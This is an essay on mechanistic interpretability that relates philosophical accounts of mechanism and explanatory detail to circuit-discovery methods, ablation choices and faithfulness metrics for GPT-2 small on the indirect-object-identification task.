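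Levy complained in 2014 that mechanists had no place for a deliberately sketchy model. Kohar's *Mechanistic explanatory texts* quotes this complaint and the reply by Craver and David Kaplan, who say that adding details improves an explanation only when the details are relevant. In their view, relevance depends on a contrast, so a complete mechanism for P rather than P′ contains all the factors relevant to that difference and no others.

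Their reply fits circuit research well because the logit difference is a contrast. Suppose one head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. This head helps explain why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" rather than "the", but not why it outputs "Mary" rather than "John". Someone who measures only the difference between the two names would be correct to leave the head out.

But this does not fully settle where to stop adding detail. Rearranging the atoms in a channel can stop a neuron from releasing neurotransmitter, so the atoms seem relevant too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver holds that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists omit details for legitimate practical reasons. Someone who prefers explanations in terms of fundamental physics could agree and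 still insist that the atomic explanation is better.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, offers a condition under which a coarse description is enough. Let X be a coarse variable, Y a finer one and E the effect to be explained. Y is conditionally irrelevant to E, given X, if

E(do(X = x, Y = y)) = E(do(X = x, Y = y′))

for every value x and for all values y and y′ that are compatible with x. The notation "do" means that someone sets the variables to these values, as opposed to just observing them. Woodward also requires that X and Y each make a difference to E when considered alone, which excludes variables that have nothing to do with E.

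Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red illustrates the condition. Here X is whether the target is red, Y is its exact shade, and E is whether the pigeon pecks. If we know nothing else, the shade matters, because changing scarlet to blue stops the pecking. Once we know the target is red, whether it is scarlet or maroon makes no difference. "Red" therefore explains this effect as well as the exact shade does, though the shade might still matter for another effect, such as how fast the pigeon pecks.

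Woodward claims only that the coarse explanation is no worse than the fine one. Once the scientist has chosen E, whether X is enough depends on the pigeon, not on what the scientist finds convenient. This is a good answer to the worry that the level of detail is arbitrary. The condition is also stronger than multiple realization, since every fine state compatible with a coarse one must have the same effect.

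Woodward's condition does not solve the carving problem, though. If we define the state of a quarter-neuron as "passing on the signal" or "not passing it on", finer facts about its channels make no further difference to whether the neuron releases neurotransmitter. So the quarter-neuron model meets the condition as easily as the textbook model does.

Someone who wants to make predictions still has a reason to prefer the textbook model. Pufferfish poison blocks a common type of sodium channel. A biologist who has learned this from other cells and knows that this neuron depends on such channels can predict that the poison will stop the release. The quarter-neuron model offers no way to use that knowledge. Similarly, researchers found passages on which GPT-2 small makes mistakes because they knew it has heads that detect repeated names. No one could have found those passages from a description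 of the model as four blocks of three layers.

### When the condition holds only approximately

Woodward acknowledges that complete conditional irrelevance may not be common, though he thinks it may be more common among the explanations scientists can actually construct. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas determine its large-scale behavior for almost all arrangements of its molecules, but in a few rare arrangements the gas would behave differently. He allows weaker versions of the condition, which require it to hold only for almost all fine-grained states, or for all those within a range that includes the most likely ones.

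These weaker versions are fine for explaining how gases normally behave, but they are risky for predicting what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs. States that are rare in testing can be common after release, and some users search for them.

Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, measure how badly a coarse causal model fits a detailed one by comparing two ways of predicting an intervention's effect in coarse terms. The first is to carry out the intervention in the detailed model and then translate the result into coarse terms. The second is to translate the intervention first and then carry it out in the coarse model. The abstraction error is the largest disagreement between the two predictions over all choices of cause and effect variables.

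One of their examples is a model of a forest in which red deer and fallow deer are combined into "deer". If wolves ate only red deer, removing 100 red deer would affect the wolves and removing 100 fallow deer would not, but the coarse model treats these as the same event. Because the measure takes the largest disagreement, good predictions about squirrels can't make up for bad ones about wolves, as they could in a faithfulness score averaged over a dataset.

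A description need not have the same level of detail throughout. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's idea to cases where a coarse description makes only some of the finer details irrelevant. Woodward expects the best explanations of behavior to mix psychological and neurobiological variables. Schooltink and Zennaro's framework lets researchers fit detailed models of some subsystems into a coarser model of the whole. Their work does not involve neural networks, but a circuit researcher could do something similar by separately describing each head that selects a name and treating the rest of the network as background.

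### What a finer description costs

Adding detail also has a statistical drawback, regardless of what counts as a good explanation. Any description of a mechanism sorts inputs into classes. Two inputs belong to the same class if the description of what happens inside the network is the same for both. A more detailed description splits these classes into smaller ones, so each contains fewer tested inputs.

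Suppose a researcher has run n tests in a class without a single failure, and wants an upper bound on the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is exactly 5%, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

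p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 500 tests, 0.05^(1/500) is about 0.994, so the bound is about 0.6%. Here is what happens to 1,000 failure-free tests when a description divides them evenly:

| Number of classes | Tests in each class | 95% upper bound on each failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 5 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 95% |

In the last row, every input has its own class, and the tests provide almost no information about any one class. Even a class that fails 95% of the time would pass a single test one time in twenty.

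The table also makes fine descriptions look better than they should, because each bound has its own 5% chance of being too low and a finer description has more bounds. To be 95% confident in all 200 bounds at once, a researcher could divide the 5% equally among them, which replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.00025. The bound for each class of five then rises from 45% to 81%.

The calculation assumes that the tests in each class are independent random draws from the same population as the new inputs in that class. Researchers often can't guarantee this. For example, the 100,000 IOI sentences came from only 15 templates, so they provide much less evidence about new kinds of sentence than 100,000 independently written sentences would. The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the classes without looking at the results.

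A more detailed description weakens the bound only for claims about particular classes of inputs. If new inputs arrive in the same proportions as the tests, all 1,000 tests count toward the overall failure rate, and the bound on that rate stays at 0.3% however detailed the description is. But we make a claim about a class when we argue that a network will behave well on a new input because it uses a certain mechanism, or when we make a forecast for a period in which the proportions may change.

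Conditional irrelevance explains why researchers can legitimately put many inputs in one class. If X determined whether the network gives the right answer, with no exceptions, one test for each value of X would be enough, because every other input with the same value would turn out the same way. Researchers need more tests because they don't know that there are no exceptions. If the network normally succeeds on inputs with a given value of X, the failure rate in that class is the proportion of exceptions, and the formula puts a limit on it.

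### What a coarser description hides

Making classes larger lowers the bounds, but a large class may contain inputs that the network handles in different ways. The bound then describes the mixture and can be badly wrong for part of the class.

A broad description can hide differences between inputs. For example, "passages in which one person gives something to another" covers both the original IOI sentences and the passages that repeat both names, on which GPT-2 small had a 23% error rate. Suppose that a thousand tests of this class included only five passages with both names repeated. The model would have a 27% chance of getting all five right, and the researcher might never suspect that they were different. A description that mentions how many names occur twice would separate the two kinds of passage, and it would add little complexity because it would create only two classes.

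*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that an earlier version of Woodward's account sometimes recommends explanations so general that they are almost empty. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. We could combine all the causes into one variable with two values, "red target, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". This variable covers more cases of pecking than "red target" does, but it hardly explains any of them.

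Woodward replies that these causes should stay separate because someone can interfere with one without affecting the others. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red targets but not to tickling, and the combined variable can't represent this difference. The same reasoning applies to a network that can reach the right answer in two ways. Calling both "the mechanism for right answers" hides the possibility that an unfamiliar input will disable only one.

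Another of her examples involves a variable with two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable fits its behavior perfectly, but it doesn't predict whether the pigeon would peck at maroon. Partly in response, Woodward revised his account and now prefers the variables that capture more of what the effect depends on. A description of a network can likewise fail to give predictions for untested inputs if researchers define its categories using only the inputs they tested.

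### From layers to exact activations

The number of classes grows quickly as the description of a transformer becomes more detailed. For a rough count, suppose we describe how GPT-2 small processes an input by recording which of its parts are active. With 12 layers, each either active or inactive, there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible patterns, already more than 1,000 tests can cover. With 144 attention heads, there are about 2 × 10^43. With 32,491 edges, the number of patterns has 9,781 digits. Recording only which components send information, not which receive it, gives a coarser description than recording every edge.

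Most of these patterns would never occur, and many inputs would share the common ones, but a description at the level of edges could still easily put nearly every test in its own class. A description that uses exact activations would almost certainly do so, because any change to the prompt changes some of the numbers.

Grouping the parts by what they do greatly reduces the number of patterns to test. The 26 heads in the IOI circuit allow about 67 million patterns, but their seven functional classes allow only 128. If 1,000 failure-free tests were spread evenly over these 128 patterns, each would get about eight tests, which gives an upper bound of about 31% on its failure rate. A coarser description with three steps that each either happen or don't would have eight patterns, with 125 tests each and a bound of 2.4%. Grouping is only worthwhile if the output doesn't depend on which head in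 a class performs the function. Researchers can check this by swapping activity between inputs that share the same coarse description and seeing whether the output changes.

Descriptions at the level of whole layers are often too coarse to tell mechanisms apart. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains one head that copies the correct name to the output and another that lowers the correct name's logit. A description that records only whether the layer is active can't distinguish inputs where the first head dominates from inputs where the second does.

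Smaller parts of a network don't always give finer classes of inputs. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues define this causally, requiring that the neuron be strongly active for two distinct concepts and that intervening on it affect behavior related to both. Sorting inputs by whether such a neuron is active puts unrelated inputs together, so the resulting class can be too broad.

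This is one reason researchers now often work with features, though they don't agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. It attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

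The dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. These features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activity can be divided into features in more than one way, so features don't determine which mechanism a network has. One dictionary might have a single feature for first names, while a longer one might have separate features for men's and women's names. Two researchers using these dictionaries could disagree about whether a network used the same mechanism for "Mary" and "John", even if they agreed on all its weights and activations.

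Woodward's condition can settle some of these disagreements. If replacing the "women's names" feature with the "men's names" feature never affects whether the network picks the right person, the shorter dictionary is good enough for IOI, though it might not be for choosing between "he" and "she".

The right units may also be missing from both dictionaries. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis based on the wrong units will fail. It presents evidence that the units that affect a language model's behavior often combine a filler with a role by multiplying two vectors. In an IOI sentence, the filler might be "Mary" and the role might be "first person mentioned". If GPT-2 small works like this, a researcher could describe what it does with roles once and apply the description to any name. The classes would then be large because the network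 really does treat the names alike, and a few hundred tests could support a prediction about untested names.

Long feature lists also make it easier to explain away failures. Suppose a network fails 10 of 1,000 tests. Among tens of thousands of features, a few may by chance be active on all ten failures and almost none of the successes. A researcher who notices this afterward could attribute the failures to a different mechanism, but that explanation would need testing on new inputs, like any other revision made after a failure.

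## Drawing the boundary of a circuit: ablation, metric and threshold

After choosing to describe GPT-2 small by its attention heads, its MLP blocks and the edges between them, a researcher has to decide which of these belong to the mechanism for IOI. Carl Craver's mutual manipulability test might help with this decision, even though it can't tell good parts from arbitrary ones, since Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons pass it.

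### What counts as inside a mechanism

A roundworm backs away when someone touches its head. A scientist can test whether a neuron is part of the mechanism for this with two kinds of experiment. In a bottom-up experiment, the scientist silences or stimulates the neuron and checks whether the worm's behavior changes. In a top-down experiment, the scientist makes the worm back away and records whether the neuron's activity changes. Craver's test, from the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, combines the two.

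Each half of the test excludes something that the other would let in. Blood flow in the brain rises while a person does a mental task, so it passes the top-down half. But preventing the rise doesn't stop the person from doing the task, so blood flow fails the other half and is not part of the mechanism. *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (Krickel, 2018) discusses Craver's example of word-stem completion, in which a person finishes a word from its first few letters. Nobody could do this without a beating heart, but doing it does not change the heartbeat, so the heartbeat is a background condition that only the top-down half excludes.

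Critics argued that the top-down half makes no sense as it stands. Nobody can change a whole behavior and then see what this does to its parts, because the parts' activity makes up the behavior, and changing the behavior already means changing some of them. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied by redescribing the experiments. They treat the behavior as a process that runs from an input (the touch) to an output (the backward movement), and they count a neuron as a component if it lies causally between the two. Three results together are enough to show this:

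1. When the scientist touches the worm while inhibiting the neuron, the worm does not back away normally.
2. When the scientist stimulates the neuron directly, the worm backs away.
3. When the scientist touches the worm and it backs away, the neuron is active.

The neuron's activity must also match across the experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies. But brushing never makes it fire that fast, so these results don't show that the neuron's firing connects brushing to cell death.

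Craver and colleagues say that a part can fail this test and still be a component. Removing one of a person's kidneys may have no visible effect because the other takes over, yet both were regulating the concentration of the blood. A bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, but stimulating the bracket can't make the bicycle go, and pedaling doesn't change the bracket.

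The revised test therefore can't exclude any part, as Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (*Ergo*). A part that fails may be irrelevant, or its removal may have no effect because another part compensates, as one kidney does for the other. They also describe a possible system in which a part passes all three experiments although no influence travels from the input through that part to the output. The input affects the part only under some background conditions, the part affects the output only under different ones, and each experiment happens to be run under conditions in which the part passes.

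Under their own theory, a mechanism's components are a set of parts, none superfluous, such that nothing can change the behavior without also changing at least one of them. This includes both kidneys and excludes the bottom bracket. But researchers can never finish testing whether a set qualifies, because an untried cause might change the behavior without changing any part in the set.

This dispute matters for circuits because a circuit leaves out far more than it includes, and a test that can only show which parts to include would not justify the omissions. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prompt GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. Their circuit for this task has 68 edges and omits about 32,000.

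### Ablation as half of the test

Researchers do the first of the three experiments when they ablate a head while the network reads an IOI sentence. They can do the second by running the network on a corrupted sentence and patching in the head's activity from the clean one. The third only requires comparing the head's activity on the two sentences. Measuring faithfulness is also a bottom-up test, like ablating a head, because the researcher manipulates the parts outside the circuit and observes the output. The faithfulness score doesn't include the comparison from the third experiment.

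Some kinds of ablation partly restore the top-down requirement that a component's activity change with the behavior. If a head's activity is the same on the clean and corrupted sentences, replacing one with the other has no effect, so the head is excluded from the circuit. Replacing its activity with zeros can still have a large effect. Similarly, stopping someone's heart prevents them from completing word stems, but giving them the heartbeat they would have had anyway changes nothing.

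Both kinds of ablation are less reliable when a network has backup components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that such tests can entirely miss causes when each is sufficient on its own to produce the effect. GPT-2 small's Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over when researchers ablate the usual Name Mover Heads, are a mild example of this problem.

### What to ablate, and what to put in its place

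Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing an ablation:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- at which token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

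They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node changes what it sends to every later component, while ablating an edge changes what the node sends to just one of them. Suppose a head sends the repeated name to two later heads, and only one of these affects the answer. Node ablation can show that the sending head matters, but finding out which connection matters requires edge ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the same form as it was specified, so a circuit specified as a list of edges should be tested by ablating edges. Wang and colleagues specified edges for IOI but measured faithfulness by ablating nodes.

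Researchers then have several options for the replacement value:

| Ablation | What replaces the component's activity |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs |
| Resample | Its activity on another input, often a matched corrupted one |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the output least |

Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They argue that replacing a component's activity can do damage in two ways: it deletes information, such as the fact that "John" has occurred twice, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head's new activity comes from a sentence about Sally while every other head is processing one about John, the later heads receive a combination that may never have occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the network relied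 on the component.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's activity with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M_a(X), M(X))]

where M(X) is the full model's output on input X, M_a(X) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over the dataset. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a*. If someone draws replacement values at random, the expected loss is an average of the losses from fixing the component at each value, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, so they can't do better either.

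On IOI, optimal ablation of the median component caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, almost 90% of the loss from zeroing a typical component comes from spoofing. A researcher who treated all of that loss as a measure of the component's importance would include too many components in the circuit.

Optimal ablation requires further choices, though. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts the constant at the component's mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps, so the result can depend on the training settings and the dataset.

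An ablation method can be sound and still be a bad choice for a given purpose. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its weights were translated from a known program rather than learned, so the correct algorithm is known. One edge carries the position of each token to an attention head. Position information is the same for every input, so resampling leaves it intact and the edge is excluded from the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the edge is included. Conmy and colleagues had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, but their search methods used corrupted activity and failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the right answer with the same ablation that the search used, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

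This edge is much like the bottom bracket. Leaving it out may be reasonable if we only want to explain why two tested inputs give different outputs. But what stays constant across the tests may change on new inputs. If a much longer input disrupted the position information, we could not predict the effect from the resampled circuit, because that information is left out of it as background.

A circuit found with one kind of ablation may fail completely when tested with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by substituting corrupted activity and then tested them with mean ablation. It reports that, on a task of completing a computer program's documentation, a circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 in this test, while one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Results seem to be more sensitive to the kind of ablation when the circuit leaves out more edges.

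### What to measure

Most IOI studies measure the logit difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. It ignores all other words. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of every possible next token:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

where P is the full network's distribution, Q is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens t. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

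Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 1.5%, while a circuit gives them 6% and 0.15%. The ratio is 40 in both cases, so the logit difference is about 3.7 for each, and the circuit matches the network perfectly by that metric. The KL divergence, however, is about 1.07 if the remaining words keep their relative proportions, which is far from 0. The circuit still favors "Mary" over "John" as strongly as the network does, but it is much less likely to output either name.

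The choice of metric also affects whether the search finds heads that lower the right name's logit. Conmy and colleagues could not recover these heads when they optimized for the logit difference, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, removing them counts as a departure from the full network, but the search still found them only at very small thresholds. Whether these heads belong to "the mechanism for IOI" depends on whether B is picking the right name or picking it with the network's usual confidence.

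### Where to stop

Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and removes edges one at a time:

1. Begin at the output and work back toward the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace its activity with the corrupted value.
3. Compute how much this raises the KL divergence from the full network.
4. If the rise is less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
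5. Repeat for the other incoming edges and then for earlier nodes.

In symbols, with G the full network, H the current circuit and H_new the same circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge if

D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ

A larger threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but these increases can add up. After n removals, the total divergence is only guaranteed to be below nτ. With τ = 0.01 and 1,000 removals, that bound is 10, which is too weak to be useful, so researchers need to test the finished circuit as a whole.

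The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change the circuit it finds. Suppose two edges each carry enough information for the right answer. ACDC discards the first one it tests, because removing it does no harm, and then keeps the second, because the answer now depends on it. If the order were reversed, ACDC would keep the other edge. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) fixes an order in its experiments for this reason.

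ACDC is slow because it runs the network again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It runs the network once on the clean input and once on the corrupted one, then uses one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change in each activity would affect the output. The score for an edge e is

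score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean

where L is the metric and the derivative is its slope at the clean activity. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of inputs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k.

The formula assumes that the slope stays constant between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the clean input and 5 on the corrupted one, and the slope of the logit difference is −0.3. The predicted change is 3 × −0.3 = −0.9. If the effect levels off once the number reaches 3, the true change is only 1 × −0.3 = −0.3. When Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the program-documentation task, its scores matched the effects of actual patching rather poorly, with an R² of 0.27.

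Choosing EAP also rules out KL divergence as the metric. On the clean run, the divergence from the full network is 0, its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores 0.

Syed and colleagues nevertheless found that EAP's circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks. A later version, EAP-IG, averages slopes at points between the two inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in models with more than 160 million weights, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. These results don't contradict each other, because the methods and models differ. But a method whose circuits closely match those found by hand doesn't necessarily find circuits that work well alone.

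Small changes to the settings of one method can matter just as much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the overlap between two circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. On the task with the years, changing both the replacement value and how EAP-IG combined scores across examples produced a circuit in a Llama model whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086.

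### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues gave early evidence of how much these choices affect a published result by retesting Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in different ways, without changing the circuit itself. The original test, which replaced nodes with their means at particular token positions, had given a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes at those positions raised the median score to well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

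A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Computing a percentage for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, but the second gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

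Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They suggest zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the network picks the right one. This is a good but limited answer to the objection that the choice of ablation is arbitrary. A researcher who has stated B precisely has a reason to prefer one ablation, and two researchers who use different ones may be explaining different things.

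But the defense doesn't cover every choice. The scores also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute each mean, and no account of IOI includes that number. The choice to average before or after taking percentages doesn't correspond to an obvious difference in the behavior either.

### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

Miller and colleagues varied the test applied to a fixed circuit, while Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the search for the circuit and traced the effects on what an analyst would write down. The motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic. Such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst with the same tools would have written a different one.

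Mahale varied seven choices in combination for GPT-2 small on IOI: the discovery objective (the quantity that the search uses to rank edges), the ablation, the source of corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the form of the prompts and the random seed that selects them. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the plan and decision rules before the main run. Every run with one of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications (combinations of options). For 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit and a statement.

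These circuits had little in common. The median pair shared 4% of their edges, and the average overlap was about 14%. That average is roughly 45 times the overlap expected by chance for circuits of the median size (200 edges), but chance overlap at that size is tiny.

A computer program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale published the program and did not use a language model for this step, because a language model's own variability would have mixed with that of the circuits. To measure disagreement, Mahale used the flip rate, the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements:

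F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give statement c. If six of ten specifications give one statement, three give a second and one gives a third, the sum is 6·5 + 3·2 + 1·0 = 36, and F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. Two different specifications picked at random would disagree 60% of the time, even though most specifications give the same statement.

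The flip rate for the 7,561 specifications was 73.2%. The maximum possible with nine different statements is about 89%. The most common statement, which resulted from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behavior comes from early layers and a distributed circuit. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it comes from late layers and a sparse circuit.

Mahale then measured how often statements still differ when both specifications share one of the choices:

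| What the two specifications share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt form | 72.3% |
| Source of corrupted inputs | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a metric reduces disagreement the most, but analysts who did so would still disagree more than half the time. The last row is the most informative for locating a mechanism. It compares only which layers dominate in circuits with the same number of edges, and more than a quarter of pairs still differ.

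Circuit size accounts for much of the headline figure. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, and the counts imply that it was the early-layer one. These circuits make up most of the 3,107 behind that statement, so the contradiction between "early" and "late" is largely between very large circuits and very small ones. Reporting circuit size next to the layers would make the reason for the disagreement much easier to see. Mahale describes size as an outcome of the threshold rule rather than a choice in the grid, and warns that it distorts several of the pooled results.

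Across all sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than random circuits of matching sizes, which had a flip rate of 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP block, so all such circuits lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The search therefore finds something about the network, but not enough to settle which layers matter.

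A stronger objection is that circuits with different edges could still compute the same thing. Mahale tested this and found little sign of it, but judging such cases requires comparing what the circuits do rather than which edges they contain.

The study covers one model and one task, though Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m. Specifications also failed to meet the threshold at very different rates across metrics. Almost none failed under comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much removing the circuit harms the behavior, while 78% failed under sufficiency, which usually measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%.

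A flip rate also depends on how many options of each kind the grid contains. Analysts do not choose their settings at random from a grid, so 73.2% is not the chance that two of them would disagree. Mahale calls the figure a lower bound because the grid lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. That seems too strong, since adding options that usually produced the most common statement would lower the flip rate. Some of the specifications that disagree may be explaining different behaviors, as Miller and colleagues would say.

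### What an analyst should declare

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a statement is stable enough to file. Let π* be the share of specifications that give the commonest statement, and α the tolerance for disagreement. The evidence is "filable" if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications would have to agree. For the IOI statements, π* was 41.1%, far below that threshold. Mahale also tried a coarser statement, with only two possible versions, for people affected by the system's decisions. Its π* was 72.9%, which is still too low.

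Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which ablation or metric is correct. The analyst declares which options are defensible and gives a citation for each. The analyst also publishes the code that turns circuits into statements, and reports π*, the flip rate and the share of specifications that each option lost.

Someone could still pass by making the statement vague. "GPT-2 small uses attention heads to pick the name" would probably get close to 100% agreement, but it would not help predict an error. Declaring only a few similar options would also raise π*. Because the rule measures agreement, all the specifications could give the same false result if they shared a flaw, such as missing every backup head.

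For a claim about a particular circuit, the declaration should include the six choices that Miller and colleagues list, the metric and how the researcher averaged it, the source of the corrupted inputs, and the search method with its threshold and order of removal. The researcher should also say which choices follow from the definition of B. For example, if B is choosing between two names, that is a reason to use the logit difference. The researcher should vary any choice that doesn't follow from B and report the results.

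Instability is easy to miss in a single run because each run returns one definite circuit. Some signs can still appear in a single run, such as faithfulness far above 100% or faithfulness that varies widely across inputs. Others appear only when the researcher repeats the search. For example, the circuit may grow from ten edges to thousands, or the edges it includes may change with the order in which edges are removed.

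These differences matter for prediction when they change whether we accept premise 3, that M is also at work on the new input. A researcher could check this by adapting Mahale's procedure. The program would turn each circuit into a forecast instead of a statement about layers, such as whether GPT-2 small will pick the right name in a passage that repeats both names. Circuits with few edges in common might still give the same forecast. If they didn't, the researcher would know before running the test that the forecast depended on the choice of boundary.

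## Telling different circuits from different mechanisms

Two searches for the same behavior can return circuits with almost no edges in common. The network may produce the behavior in two different ways. Alternatively, the search may be noisy, or many parts of the network could each reproduce the behavior, and the two searches may have picked different ones. The mismatch is a reason to doubt predictions about untested inputs only if the network has two ways of producing the behavior, because tests of one then provide little evidence about inputs that use the other.

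### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of an explanation rule out all but one. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. They built networks small enough to check the candidate explanations by exhaustive search. One has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

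They first tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, from algorithms to the network. They counted 56 logical formulas that are equivalent to XOR and shallow enough for such a network. When they searched the network for two of these, they found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

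Which formula a network uses can matter for predicting its outputs. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Suppose something unusual about an input holds one gate at 0. The network gets both 1,0 and 0,1 wrong if that gate computes "A or B", but only 1,0 wrong if it computes "A without B".

The raw counts overstate the problem, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two, and so does one algorithm located in two places. But we can't dismiss the result that two different algorithms both passed the test perfectly.

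The counts also grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The counts fell when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so it is hard to say what these toy results imply for them. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

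Some direct evidence comes from language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two subgraphs that both perform IOI with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their structure.

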